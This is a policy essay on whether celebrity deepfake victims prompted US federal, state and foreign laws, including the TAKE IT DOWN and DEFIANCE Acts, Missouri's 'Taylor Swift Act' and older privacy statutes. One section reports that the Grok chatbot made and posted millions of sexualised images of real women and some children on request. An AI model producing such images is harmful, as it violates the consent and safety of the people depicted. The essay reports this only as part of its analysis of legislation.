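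When Cory Booker objected to the bill on 25 September, Cruz said that the other 99 senators had cleared it and that Booker, a New Jersey senator, was denying an explanation to Mani, a New Jersey girl. Booker answered that he wanted to protect people from harassment without "unintended criminal consequences" (Congressional Record). Naming a victim from an opponent's own state puts pressure on him that a national statistic can't. Booker maintained his objection that day, but the Senate passed the bill on 3 December.

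The bill then came close to passing in the House. Congressional leaders included it in a year-end spending package, but Elon Musk urged Republicans to reject the package, and the shorter version that replaced it left the bill out. Woodward (2024), in *Democrats and Republicans have a common enemy*, reported that Musk's intervention had derailed both Cruz's and Ocasio-Cortez's efforts.

Cruz reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 13 February. On 3 March the first lady, Melania Trump, held a roundtable at the Capitol with Berry and another teenager, and she took Berry as a guest to her husband's address to Congress. The House approved the bill on 28 April by 409 votes to 2. The two opponents, the Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, thought it could lead to censorship. President Trump signed the bill in the Rose Garden on 19 May, with Berry present.

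### What each measure does

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Federal prosecutors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against platforms | The victim, in federal court |
| Against whom | People who publish or threaten to publish the images, and platforms that don't remove them | People who knowingly make or share a sexual deepfake, request and receive one, or hold one intending to share it |
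| Consequence | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; removal within 48 hours | $150,000, or $250,000 if tied to assault, stalking or harassment, or actual losses and profits |
| Real images | Covered | Expands the 2022 right to sue over them |
| Status in early December 2026 | Law; platforms' duty in force since 19 May 2026 | Passed by the Senate, no House vote |

The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect at once. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it without consent and either meant to cause harm or caused it. The image must also not be a matter of public concern. For a fake of a minor, they must prove that the defendant meant to humiliate or harass the child or had a sexual motive.

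To have an image removed under the Take It Down Act, the victim or a representative sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the image and states that it was published without consent. The platform has 48 hours to take it down and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Email services and internet access providers are exempt. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable, and the act gives the person who posted it no way to appeal. Some free-speech groups opposed the rule for that reason, and *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, called the technology industry's support for the act shortsighted.

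Congress left some doubt about whether the removal rule covers deepfakes. As the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out, the criminal sections distinguish an "intimate visual depiction" from a "digital forgery", while the removal section mentions only the first. A court could conclude that platforms need to remove only real images. The broader reading is more persuasive, because the act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and because the narrow reading would exclude Berry's own pictures. The act also doesn't define "publish", so it is unclear whether sending a fake to one person by direct message is a crime.

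The two measures would apply differently to the man at Alexis Jones's gym. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a prosecutor could charge him for the Instagram post, and Instagram would have to remove it within two days. Showing people at the gym the images on his phone would probably not count as publishing them online. Under the DEFIANCE Act, Jones could sue him for making the images as well as for sharing them. She would have ten years to sue, could use a pseudonym, and would not have to persuade a prosecutor to act. But she would need a lawyer, and he would need enough money to pay her. Todd Helmus, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, said in early 2024 that it isn't worth suing somebody who can't pay. A $150,000 award against a fifteen-year-old boy in Aledo would mean little unless his parents were liable.

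The new crime did not quickly reduce the supply of sexual deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no lasting drop on three websites in the months after the House vote.

### Grok and the anonymous victims

Sponsors reintroduced the DEFIANCE Act on 21 May 2025, two days after Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The bill sat in the Senate Judiciary Committee for almost eight months before a scandal broke in which few of the victims were famous.

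In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real people on request and post the results publicly. Many asked it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis, transparent clothes or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images from Grok and estimated that it had made roughly three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. A few of the people in the sample were celebrities, including Swift, but most had just posted a photograph of themselves.

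X limited the image tool to paying subscribers on 9 January, and on 14 January it said Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Governments had begun to act before then.

| Date in 2026 | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Gave X 72 hours to deal with the images and report back |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok, the first country to do so |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
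| 12 January | United Kingdom | The regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation; ministers promised to bring into force a ban on creating such images |
| 13 January | United States | The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act |
| 14 January | California | The attorney general opened an investigation |
| 26 January | European Union | The European Commission opened a formal investigation |

Most of these governments used powers they already had. Britain's Parliament had passed its ban in 2025, and ministers only had to bring it into force. The US Senate had a text it had already approved once. None of them wrote a new statute in January, so the episode supports Kingdon's and Birkland's view that the response to a shock depends on whether somebody has a measure ready.

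Mollenkamp reported in CQ Roll Call that the Senate passed the bill in the wake of the outcry over AI-generated images. The bill had gone eight months without committee action, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Grok images very probably sped up passage, and did so more than the Swift deepfakes had. In 2024, the Senate took almost six months to pass the bill after it was introduced in response to the Swift images.

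This scandal fits better with the idea that legislators need a widely publicized story than with the idea that they need a famous victim. Musk owned both the chatbot and the platform and is at least as well known as Swift, so the press would have covered the scandal whoever was in the pictures. Reporters could also see the images being made in public, whereas the classmate in Aledo sent his privately.

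American law gave these women and children limited help at the time. Platforms had no federal duty to remove images until that May. The criminal ban was in force, but it covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so it would not normally cover a picture of a woman in a bikini. The DEFIANCE Act would have let some victims sue the users who had requested the images, if they could identify them. It is less clear whether they could have sued xAI for producing the images, because they would have had to show that the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that they had not consented.

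### Stuck in the House

On 22 January 2026 Ocasio-Cortez and Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican who leads the bill with her, held an event outside the Capitol with Paris Hilton. Axios' *Paris Hilton joins AOC in fight against AI porn* (2026) reported a large crowd. Hilton's ex-boyfriend leaked an intimate video of her when she was 19, and she says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online. The sponsors said their talks with House leaders were progressing, and Garcia wrote in *Paris Hilton joins forces with AOC to push for new law* that Speaker Mike Johnson already supported the legislation.

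No vote followed. In July, Politico quoted people working on the bill who said Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible run for president in 2028. One of them said nothing else was blocking it, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). The bill had nearly 60 House co-sponsors from both parties. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, called it very important but said no committee action was planned. Lee said she had "growing concern" and that the question of who gets credit should not prevent a vote.

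These sources were anonymous and wanted the bill to pass, so they had a reason to blame the leadership. But nobody has publicly offered a better explanation. Semblen found no member of Congress on record against the bill, and OpenAI became the first AI company to endorse it (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement of DEFIANCE Act*).

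On 2 December 2026 the bill was still "at the desk" in the House, meaning that the House had not sent it to a committee and the leadership could call a vote at any time. Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* told supporters that Johnson's decision was the only remaining obstacle.

### Why only one became law

The victims' age is the most obvious explanation, but it is not enough on its own. Few politicians want to vote against a 14-year-old victim, and Cruz kept Berry and Mani at the centre of his campaign, so their age may have helped his bill a great deal. But Durbin also talked about schoolgirls, and Mani had first campaigned for Morelle's bill, which the House Judiciary Committee ignored.

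The form of the remedy mattered at some stages. Lummis objected to the DEFIANCE Act because she feared lawsuits, then co-sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap endorsed Cruz's bill, although under Wilson's scheme we would expect platforms to fight a duty imposed on them. They probably found the duty easy to meet, since most already banned such images and the act protects them when they remove too much. Opposing it in front of Berry would also have looked bad. But the Senate has twice passed the right to sue without an objection, so fear of lawsuits can't explain the delay in 2026.

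Party explains more. Counting the two earlier bills, all four went to a House with a Republican majority.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD Act | Klobuchar (Democrat) | Passed, July 2024 | Did not pass |
| Morelle's bill | Morelle (Democrat) | No vote | No committee action |
| DEFIANCE Act | Durbin and Ocasio-Cortez (Democrats) | Passed, July 2024 and January 2026 | No vote |
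| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Cruz and María Elvira Salazar (Republicans) | Passed, December 2024 and February 2025 | Passed, April 2025 |

Cruz also became chair of the Commerce Committee in January 2025, so he could advance his own bill. The Senate passed it within a month of its reintroduction. In 2024, when he was in the minority, the bill took almost six months to pass the Senate, about as long as the DEFIANCE Act.

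Melania Trump's support came after the Senate had finished with the bill, so it can only have mattered in the House, where the other bills died. She held her roundtable eight weeks before the vote, and after that a Republican member who opposed the bill would have been opposing the president's wife. But House leaders had already accepted the bill for the spending package in December, before she campaigned for it, so she most likely sped up its passage rather than caused it. She was a celebrity but not a victim, and she may have done more for Berry's bill than Swift's injury did for Durbin's. Hilton has been both a celebrity and a victim, and her two visits have not produced a vote. The difference seems to be that Melania Trump had influence over the people who decide what the House votes on.

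Comparing these two bills cannot isolate the effect of a famous victim. They also differ in their remedies, their sponsors' party and power, and their support from the White House, and with only two cases, any of these differences could have been decisive. Adding the SHIELD Act and Morelle's bill makes party look more important, but four bills are still very few, and the same small group of senators wrote three of them.

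Both bills followed the Swift images, and no one can say whether Cruz's office would have answered McAdams in April 2024 without the national attention to deepfakes that January. Once the TAKE IT DOWN Act was law, House members could think Congress had dealt with the problem, which may have hurt the DEFIANCE Act's chances. Separating these influences would require many legislatures facing the same images at the same time, with different parties in charge and different local victims.

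## Whether new laws followed the famous cases, by state and country

The fifty state legislatures come closer to that experiment than Congress does. The Swift images reached every state in the same week of January 2024, and the states differ in ruling party, local industries, legislative calendars and school scandals. They have also passed enough deepfake laws to make counting worthwhile.

### The jump in 2024

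Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) lists 174 state laws from 2019 to 10 July 2025. Of these, 64 are from 2025 and 82% are from 2024 or later, which implies about 79 laws in 2024 and about 31 from 2019 to 2023.

| Period | State deepfake laws | By about 10 July |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | about 31, or six a year | |
| 2024 | about 79 | 52 |
| 2025 | at least 64 | 64 |
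| 2026 | at least 58 | about 58 |

The two reports agree about as well as rounded percentages allow. If the 31 older laws are the 13% that Ryan dates to before 2024, the total should be about 238. The earlier 174 laws and the 58 from 2026 add up to 232, so about six would date from the second half of 2025, when few legislatures meet.

The number of laws jumped between 2023 and 2024 and has stayed near the new level. A famous case in January 2024 could explain that pattern, but so could several other things.

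The number of bills rose much more than a bill's chance of passing. State legislators introduced an average of 28 deepfake bills a year from 2019 to 2023 and 294 in roughly the first half of 2024, according to Ballotpedia (2024). The 31 laws from the earlier period equal 22% of its roughly 140 bills. The 79 laws from 2024 equal 27% of the 294 bills, but the real rate must be somewhat lower because legislators kept filing bills after June. Both rates are rough because legislatures often merge several bills into one law. Still, whatever happened around the start of 2024 seems to have led many more legislators to file bills without making their colleagues much more willing to pass them.

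Party seemed to matter a great deal in the US House but mattered much less in the states. States where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers passed 80 of the 174 laws, states under full Democratic control passed 69, and states with divided government passed 25. Governors vetoed only seven deepfake bills in that period.

Other trackers confirm the jump, but their counts differ. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, analysed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and also found a surge in 2024, with most bills about politics or sexual content. Ballotpedia's figures imply more than 400 bills over the same years. For 2025, MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) lists 301 bills and 68 laws, while the tracker CAID lists only 125 bills. CAID found one deepfake bill in 2022.

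The trackers probably disagree because it is hard to decide which laws to count. For example, some states have banned computer-generated sexual images of children since the 1990s, and Ballotpedia includes such bills only if legislators introduced them in 2019 or later. A difference of ten or twenty laws between two years therefore means little, but a rise from six laws a year to 79 is too large for the counting rules to explain.

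### What else changed that winter

Bills about every kind of AI were multiplying at the time. By 7 February 2024 state legislators were considering 407 AI bills, up from 67 a year earlier, according to an industry count in Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024). Nearly half concerned deepfakes, which leaves more than 200 about other matters, such as bias and facial recognition. Bills on those other matters had therefore at least tripled within a year, even if all 67 earlier bills were about them. The Taylor Swift case can't have caused that increase, and a much likelier cause is ChatGPT, which had brought AI to the attention of almost every legislator since late 2022.

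The legislative calendar also makes any event in late January look influential. Most state legislatures convene in January and stop accepting new bills some weeks later, so a wave of bills follows the third week of January every year. States introduced 211 AI bills in January 2024. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold no regular session in even-numbered years, so their legislators normally had to wait until 2025 to respond to the Swift images. Some of the growth in 2025 is therefore a delayed response to events in 2024 or 2023.

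There were also cheap image generators, a presidential election and the first widely reported school cases, in Westfield and Aledo in October 2023. The school cases came just in time for legislators to write bills for the 2024 sessions.

Comparing laws on sexual deepfakes with laws on election deepfakes should help isolate Swift's influence, since her images had no bearing on elections. Kramer (2024), an analyst at the government-relations firm MultiState, counted nine states with laws against sexual deepfakes in early February 2024. Five states had election deepfake laws at that point: California, Texas, Michigan, Minnesota and Washington. The later figures in the table are from Ballotpedia.

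| Date | States with a law on sexual deepfakes | States with a law on election deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 9 | 5 |
| Start of 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
| July 2026 | 48 | 33 |

Laws on sexual deepfakes and laws on election deepfakes both spread quickly in 2024, and the number of states with election laws grew slightly faster in proportion. If the Swift case had been the main cause, one would expect the sexual deepfake laws to have spread faster. The case may still have contributed, since the Biden robocall and the approaching vote helped the election laws along, and the sexual deepfake laws might have lagged behind without it.

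The numbers of new state laws on sexual and political deepfakes diverged only in 2025. By July of that year, states had passed 42 laws on sexual deepfakes and eight on political ones. The election was over by then, and the Swift images were a year old. Continuing local cases explain the difference better than the Swift images do. MultiState, which found that legislators in every state introduced a bill on sexual deepfakes in 2025, points to the many high schools that have had to deal with fakes of their students. Many of these laws also specifically cover sexual images of children, and the case of an adult singer has little bearing on that subject.

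### Bills already under way

The filing dates of individual bills are better evidence than totals, because the Swift images can't have prompted a bill filed before 24 January 2024.

| Bill | Before or after 24 January 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Election bills in at least seven states | Before: pending in December 2023 | Varied |
| Indiana House Bill 1047, sexual deepfakes | Before: filed 8 January | Law, 12 March 2024 |
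| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, voices | Before: announced 10 January | Law, 21 March 2024 |
| South Dakota's bill on AI-made sexual images of children | Probably before: passed the Senate around 31 January | Law, 2024 |
| Missouri House Bill 2573, the "Taylor Swift Act" | After: filed 30 January | Died in 2024 |

These few bills with known dates are not a random sample of the hundreds filed that winter. But the only one that certainly came after the images is the one named after Swift, and it failed.

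Indiana is the clearest case. Sharon Negele, a Republican, filed a bill to add computer-generated images to the state's 2019 law on revenge pornography. Indiana Courts (2024) reported on 12 January that prosecutors testified for the bill, public defenders opposed it on First Amendment grounds, and the committee approved it 10–0. The bill also covered the deadline for victims of child sexual abuse to claim against bankrupt organisations such as the Boy Scouts. The House passed it 82–0 on 18 January, according to FastDemocracy, six days before the images spread.

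The Swift scandal does not seem to have sped up the Indiana bill. The Senate held the first reading on 25 January, at the height of the scandal, but did not pass the bill until 27 February, whereas the House had taken ten days. This delay was normal, because in most legislatures the second chamber waits until the middle of the session to take up the other's bills.

The prosecutors who pressed for action had come across images they couldn't prosecute. They told Indiana legislators that such images were becoming more common (WFYI, 2024). In South Dakota, Attorney General Marty Jackley said that state investigators had handed some cases to federal officials because no state law fitted them, according to NewsNation. Unlike Olson's scattered victims, prosecutors have an association, a regular place in committee hearings and a practical reason to keep asking for new laws. They may have done more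 than any celebrity to help anonymous victims in the states.

Legislators in other states could also use model bills written by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative, pro-business group. It was offering one bill to criminalise fake sexual images of children and another to let victims sue over non-consensual sexual deepfakes.

On 6 February 2024 Kramer counted 55 bills on sexual deepfakes in 23 states. Some must have been introduced after the Swift images appeared, but he wrote that these bills "were already a priority for lawmakers", and those in Indiana, South Dakota and Utah had passed one chamber. He expected the scandal to make the subject a higher priority. That would mean the images sped up legislation that was under way, though for most states no one has shown by how much.

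Not every fake of a celebrity draws a major response. Two weeks before the sexual images of Taylor Swift appeared, social media ads used a fake version of her to promote Le Creuset cookware (Fortune, 2024). The ads made the news that week but prompted no comparable response.

### Missouri's "Taylor Swift Act"

Missouri ought to be a good place to find Swift's influence. She visited often that winter because she was dating a Kansas City Chiefs player, and a legislator put her name on a bill within a week.

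Adam Schwadron, a Republican state representative from St. Charles, Missouri, filed House Bill 2573, the Taylor Swift Act, on 30 January 2024, the same day Durbin introduced the DEFIANCE Act in Washington. It would have let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves and made it a felony to disclose one, or threaten to, in order to harm the person shown. Schwadron said that Swift's "notoriety" would draw attention to the subject, and that she had been able to get her images removed but "regular Missourians" would not, according to Missourinet's *St. Charles lawmaker files Taylor Swift Act* (2024). He also spoke as the father of two daughters (KSDK).

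By his own account, then, Swift's case largely publicised a problem that other people had, a role she never agreed to. Her case also prompted the filing, since he chose that week to do it.

The text seems to have come from elsewhere. Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1887*, the version that another Republican, Wendy Hausman, introduced two years later, raises the penalty for a fake that could affect a government proceeding, "including the administration of an election or the conduct of foreign relations". A state legislator drafting from scratch would be unlikely to mention foreign relations, and the wording closely follows the federal bill that Joe Morelle introduced eight months before the Swift images.

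Missouri's 2024 bill had a public hearing on 5 March, and the committee approved it on 26 March (Open States' *HB 2573*). The House took no further action. A Senate version died without a hearing. In 2025 the House passed a similar bill by Cecelie Williams, but it did not become law, and at the start of 2026 Missouri still had no law on sexual deepfakes.

Supporters of the Taylor Swift Act then tried again in both chambers. Nobody spoke against Senator Travis Fitzwater's version at its hearing in January 2026, according to Missourinet's *Missouri Senator Fitzwater revives Taylor Swift Act to fight deepfake misuse* (2026). In the House, seven legislators presented seven deepfake bills to one committee in the same week. They disagreed about penalties, definitions and whether to regulate platforms. George Hruza, a Republican member, said he had "no clue which one" to consider, and the Democrat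 Wick Thomas complained that members could not ask useful questions about so many bills at once (KCUR's *A Missouri bill named for Taylor Swift targets deepfakes* (2026)).

The committee merged Hausman's bill with four others, dropped Swift's name, and added a duty on websites to remove fakes within 48 hours of a request, much like the one in the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. As introduced, Hausman's bill made it a crime to disclose any digital depiction of a child, or a sexual one of an adult if the person sharing it intended or recklessly risked harm. The committee's text, Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill Nos. 1887, 2361, 1913, 2862 & 2321*, mistakenly removed the words limiting the first offense to children. Read literally, it would have made it a felony to share any realistic, digitally altered picture of anybody, such as a retouched wedding photograph, even without nudity or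 bad intent.

The full House seems to have passed a narrower version of the bill on 20 April, by 145 votes to 3. By then members had added a ban on advertising AI as a therapist and strict limits on children's use of social media. The bill was named after a world-famous singer when it entered the House. Members named the social media part after Megan Meier, a St. Charles teenager who killed herself after cyberbullying (KBIA's *Missouri moves to protect minors from AI deepfakes* (2026)). A Senate committee scheduled a hearing for 29 April, but the bill died when the session ended on 15 May (BillTrack50's *MO HB1887*).

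A different bill had already become law. On 3 April, *15 deepfake bills enacted so far this year* (Ryan, 2026) listed Missouri, Alaska and Ohio as the three states without a deepfake law. Four days later Governor Mike Kehoe signed House Bill 2273, a long package on child sex trafficking, grooming and other sexual offences that also makes it an offence to disclose an intimate digital depiction. Reports of the signing quote the sponsors on trafficking and vulnerable children, and don't mention Swift (Missourinet, *Gov. Kehoe signs three Missouri bills into law*, 2026). The only victims' names in the official summary (Missouri House of Representatives, *SS SCS HCS HBs 2273, 1946, 1814 & 2551*) are in the title of the part on grooming, "Evie and Sophie's Law".

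The law that finally passed kept parts of the Taylor Swift Act. The new offence has the same name as Schwadron's, the same section number as the one Hausman proposed, and a similar increase in penalty for fakes that disrupt government or cause violence. But it leaves out the right to sue, with its fixed award of $150,000. Prosecutors must also show an intent to harass or threaten, whereas recklessness about harm would have been enough under the Swift bills. The law would therefore fit Swift's own case rather badly, because somebody who shares fakes of a star for fun could argue that they meant to threaten no one.

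Swift's case prompted a Missouri bill within six days, but the bill had not passed after 27 months. The case may have introduced Missouri to language that legislators later reused, but the Senate passed that language only in a bill about children. By late July only one state had no deepfake law.

### Election deepfakes and the Biden robocall

States began passing laws on election deepfakes before one had disrupted an American election. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. California followed that October with a 60-day rule. In May 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, had spread online and alarmed politicians after somebody slowed it down so that she seemed drunk. But the video was an ordinary edit, not a deepfake, and Texas legislators had filed their bill months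 earlier.

These laws on election deepfakes fit poorly with the theory that legislators wait for a victim. Legislators probably didn't wait because they were potential victims themselves. A state representative can picture a fake video of herself in the last week of a campaign far more easily than a fake nude of a fifteen-year-old. Wilson's scheme supports the same explanation, since candidates and parties are a small group with a great deal to lose, and in this case they also write the law.

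By 22 December 2023 at least seven states had bills waiting for the 2024 sessions, according to Bloomberg Law's *More States to Push Laws Banning AI Election Deepfakes in 2024* (2023). Together the bills would have covered about half of American voters. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned for such laws in many states, was already saying they were urgently needed.

Robocalls in Joe Biden's cloned voice reached New Hampshire voters on 21 January 2024. By 26 January, legislators in 20 states had introduced bills on campaign deepfakes (Politico Pro's *State AI Regulations*, 2024). Five days is too short for the robocalls to have prompted most of these bills, but they probably helped sponsors by giving them a real example.

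The federal response was faster than any state's and needed no new statute. On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers need the recipient's prior consent to use one, with narrow exceptions. The robocall greatly sped up a decision that was coming anyway, since the commission had opened an inquiry into AI calls the previous November and 26 state attorneys general had already urged it to read the law this way.

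The consultant behind the robocall worked for a rival candidate. He later said he had wanted to show how dangerous AI was, and boasted that $500 had bought him about $5 million worth of publicity and regulatory action. If that is true, he staged the call partly to prompt a rule like the one that followed, though he had good reason to invent a noble motive afterwards. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025, and the commission fined him $6 million.

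In California, a parody video of Kamala Harris helped to build support for an election law and later helped to bring it down. Elon Musk shared the video in July 2024. It used a cloned voice to make Harris appear to call herself unfit for office, and its maker, Christopher Kohls, had labelled it a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom replied that such videos should be illegal and that he would soon sign a bill to ban them. The legislature had been working on that bill, Assembly Bill 2839, since early that year, so the video didn't cause it, but Newsom's reply made the video the bill's best-known target.

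Newsom signed the bill on 17 September, and it took effect immediately. Kohls sued the same day. The act banned materially deceptive election content for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days after it. On 2 October a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked nearly all of it, calling most of the act "a hammer instead of a scalpel", according to Ballotpedia. He made that order permanent in August 2025 and wrote that the state could not "pre-emptively sterilize political content". A companion law that would have required platforms to block such content was struck down the same month because it conflicted with Section 230. California has appealed.

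A court has also blocked Hawaii's law (MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*). Most of the laws still in force allow a deepfake if it carries a disclaimer, and many apply only in the last 90 days before a vote. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas forbid deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer, which makes their laws more vulnerable to the argument that defeated California. Politicians could pass these laws easily because they understood the harm at first hand, but the First Amendment limits legislatures most when they regulate speech about politicians.

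### Actors, contracts and the union

On the day Newsom signed the election bills, he also signed two laws for performers at the Los Angeles headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. New York has passed similar measures. Of all the state laws, these have the strongest link to famous people, and that link comes more from the union than from harm to any particular celebrity.

New York acted first, with a 2020 law that gave heirs control over digital replicas of dead performers in scripted works for 40 years after death. The law also let living people sue over sexual deepfakes. SAG-AFTRA had spent years lobbying for it, long before "Heart on My Sleeve" or the Swift images.

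Then came the strike of 2023, which lasted 118 days. The resulting contract requires film and television producers to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and to pay for its use. But a union contract binds only the employers who sign it. California's Assembly Bill 2602, which the union sponsored, extends the main protection to everyone. It cancels a contract clause that lets somebody use a digital replica of a person if three things are all true:

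- the replica would do work that the person could have done in person;
- the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of how they will use it;
- neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the deal.

Suppose an extra hired for one day's filming signs a form allowing the studio to scan her and use the scan in any production, forever. She has no lawyer and no union. Under the new rule, the studio can't enforce that clause, because it would let a copy do her future work without describing that work. The rest of the contract stands, so she still gets her day's pay. If the form had described a particular crowd scene in a particular film, the clause would be valid.

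New York adopted nearly the same rule later in 2024, and both took effect at the start of 2025. The two legislatures are unlikely to have arrived at the same three conditions separately, so they probably drew on a shared source, most obviously the union and its contract.

The second California law, Assembly Bill 1836, lets heirs recover at least $10,000 from anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film or recording without consent. A famous case of a kind came in January 2024, when two podcasters released an hour-long imitation of the comedian George Carlin, who had died in 2008, and his estate sued. The imitation may have helped that bill, but it can't have done much for the contract rule, which protects living people, most of them not famous.

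The strike triggered the contract rule in the strict sense, because the union's demands determined both its timing and its content. Well-known actors picketed and attended the signing, where Fran Drescher, the union's president, stood beside Newsom. But the union had reason to want the law whether or not a star had been cloned. Studios also had little reason to fight the rule, because their own contract already imposed it on them.

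### India, South Korea and Denmark

Comparisons with other countries are looser because their constitutions and legislatures differ too much for anything like a controlled test, but in three countries a famous victim's role is unusually clear.

In November 2023 a video spread in India that appeared to show the film star Rashmika Mandanna entering a lift. Somebody had put her face on the body of Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer with a much smaller following. Both women were victims, but most of the coverage was about Mandanna. Within days, the technology ministry reminded platforms of their existing duty to remove such fakes quickly after a complaint. Later that month the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised new regulations within weeks. In January 2024 the Delhi police arrested a man who they said had made the video to gain followers.

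The regulations took more than two years. In February 2026 the government required platforms to label AI-made material and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. By then India had held a general election with many deepfakes, and several film stars had won court orders to protect their voices and faces. Ministers responded immediately to Mandanna's case, but calling it the trigger for rules that came so much later would overstate its role.

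South Korea acted much faster for victims whose names the public never learned. In August 2024 journalists and students exposed Telegram chat groups whose members traded fake nudes of classmates, teachers and women soldiers, often sorted by school. Students circulated lists of hundreds of schools that might be affected. On 26 September the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison, and raised the maximum sentence for making them to seven years.

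Famous Koreans had been targets for years. The security company Security Hero estimated in 2023 that South Korean singers and actresses made up 53% of the people shown in the deepfake pornography it examined worldwide. Their agencies complained and sometimes sued, but the cases involving students led to a change in the law within weeks. Parents across the country could imagine their own daughters on one of the lists, and that seems to have mattered more than the fame of any single victim.

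South Korea also acted quickly because it has a single legislative chamber, the president had ordered a crackdown, and legislators only had to amend a 2020 law that already banned making sexual deepfakes for distribution. They had passed that law after an earlier Telegram scandal in which blackmailers forced women and girls to film themselves, so the country already had experienced campaigners and a public that knew what such Telegram groups did. Birkland's view that events matter more when somebody is ready to use them fits this case better than Missouri, where people were ready but each had a different bill.

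Denmark had no comparable event. In June 2025 its government announced a plan, supported by most parties in parliament, to amend copyright law so that everyone would have a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, voice and body. The protection would last for 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. Danes had seen political deepfakes, including a 2024 video by the Danish People's Party showing a fake prime minister abolishing Christian holidays. But the culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, presented the plan as a matter of principle and did not tie it to any one victim.

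Organised interests were also involved in Denmark. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents the creative industries, wanted the change, and the draft has a separate section for performing artists. Danish governments also commonly agree a bill's main terms with other political parties before introducing it, and a minister who already has the votes has less need for a victim's story to win support.

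## Whom the resulting laws protect

Congress and California passed three privacy laws in the 1980s and 1990s after well-known people were harmed. All three are old enough to show whether a law written after one person's injury stays limited to that kind of injury.

### Bork, Schaeffer and Diana

In September 1987, while the Senate was considering Robert Bork for the Supreme Court, a Washington weekly published a list of 146 films his household had rented from a local video shop. The films were harmless, and many were by Hitchcock or starred Cary Grant. The reporter, Michael Dolan, thought publishing the list was justified because Bork had argued that Americans had only the privacy rights that legislatures gave them. Senators of both parties were appalled, and some were probably worried about their own rental records. President Reagan signed the Video Privacy Protection Act in November 1988.

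Congress wrote the Video Privacy Protection Act to cover little beyond the injury that prompted it. A video shop that knowingly disclosed what a customer had rented or bought would owe at least $2,500, plus legal fees. An early draft also protected library records, but the sponsors dropped that part after a dispute over police access. The act did not cover bookshops, record shops, magazine publishers or doctors. Federal rules on medical privacy took effect only in 2003, so for about fifteen years federal law protected a list of rented films more strictly than most medical files.

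The act's coverage grew because its drafters had included the words "similar audio visual materials" in the definition. In 2012 a federal court relied on those words to apply the act to the streaming service Hulu. Lawyers have since used it against websites that show videos and send Facebook the identities of viewers.

In July 1989, an obsessed fan shot and killed Rebecca Schaeffer, a 21-year-old actress in the television comedy *My Sister Sam*, at her door in Los Angeles. He had paid a private detective, who got her address from California's motor vehicle department. Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act five years later, as part of a large crime bill. By then its sponsors could also cite other victims, including women whom anti-abortion campaigners had traced through the license plates of cars parked at clinics.

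The Driver's Privacy Protection Act bars state motor vehicle departments from releasing a driver's name, address or photograph except for one of fourteen permitted reasons. Licensed detectives may still get records for a reason on that list. At first, states could also sell drivers' details to marketers unless the driver objected. Congress changed this in 1999 to require the driver's consent.

But the act covers only one source of addresses. In July 2020 a gunman who had compiled a file on the federal judge Esther Salas went to her New Jersey home and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. New Jersey then passed a law that lets judges, prosecutors and police officers have their addresses removed from the internet. Congress passed a similar law for federal judges in 2022, but neither law would cover an actress in Schaeffer's position.

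Of these cases, Princess Diana's death matches the resulting law least closely. She died in a car crash in Paris in August 1997, with a drunk driver at the wheel and photographers in pursuit. California's law, in force from January 1999, let people sue photographers who trespassed to get pictures of their private or family life, or who used a telephoto lens to get pictures they could otherwise have got only by trespassing. Courts could triple the damages. The law did not specifically address car chases. Legislators added assaults by photographers in 2005 and reckless driving in 2010. The first photographer charged under the driving rule had been chasing Justin Bieber.

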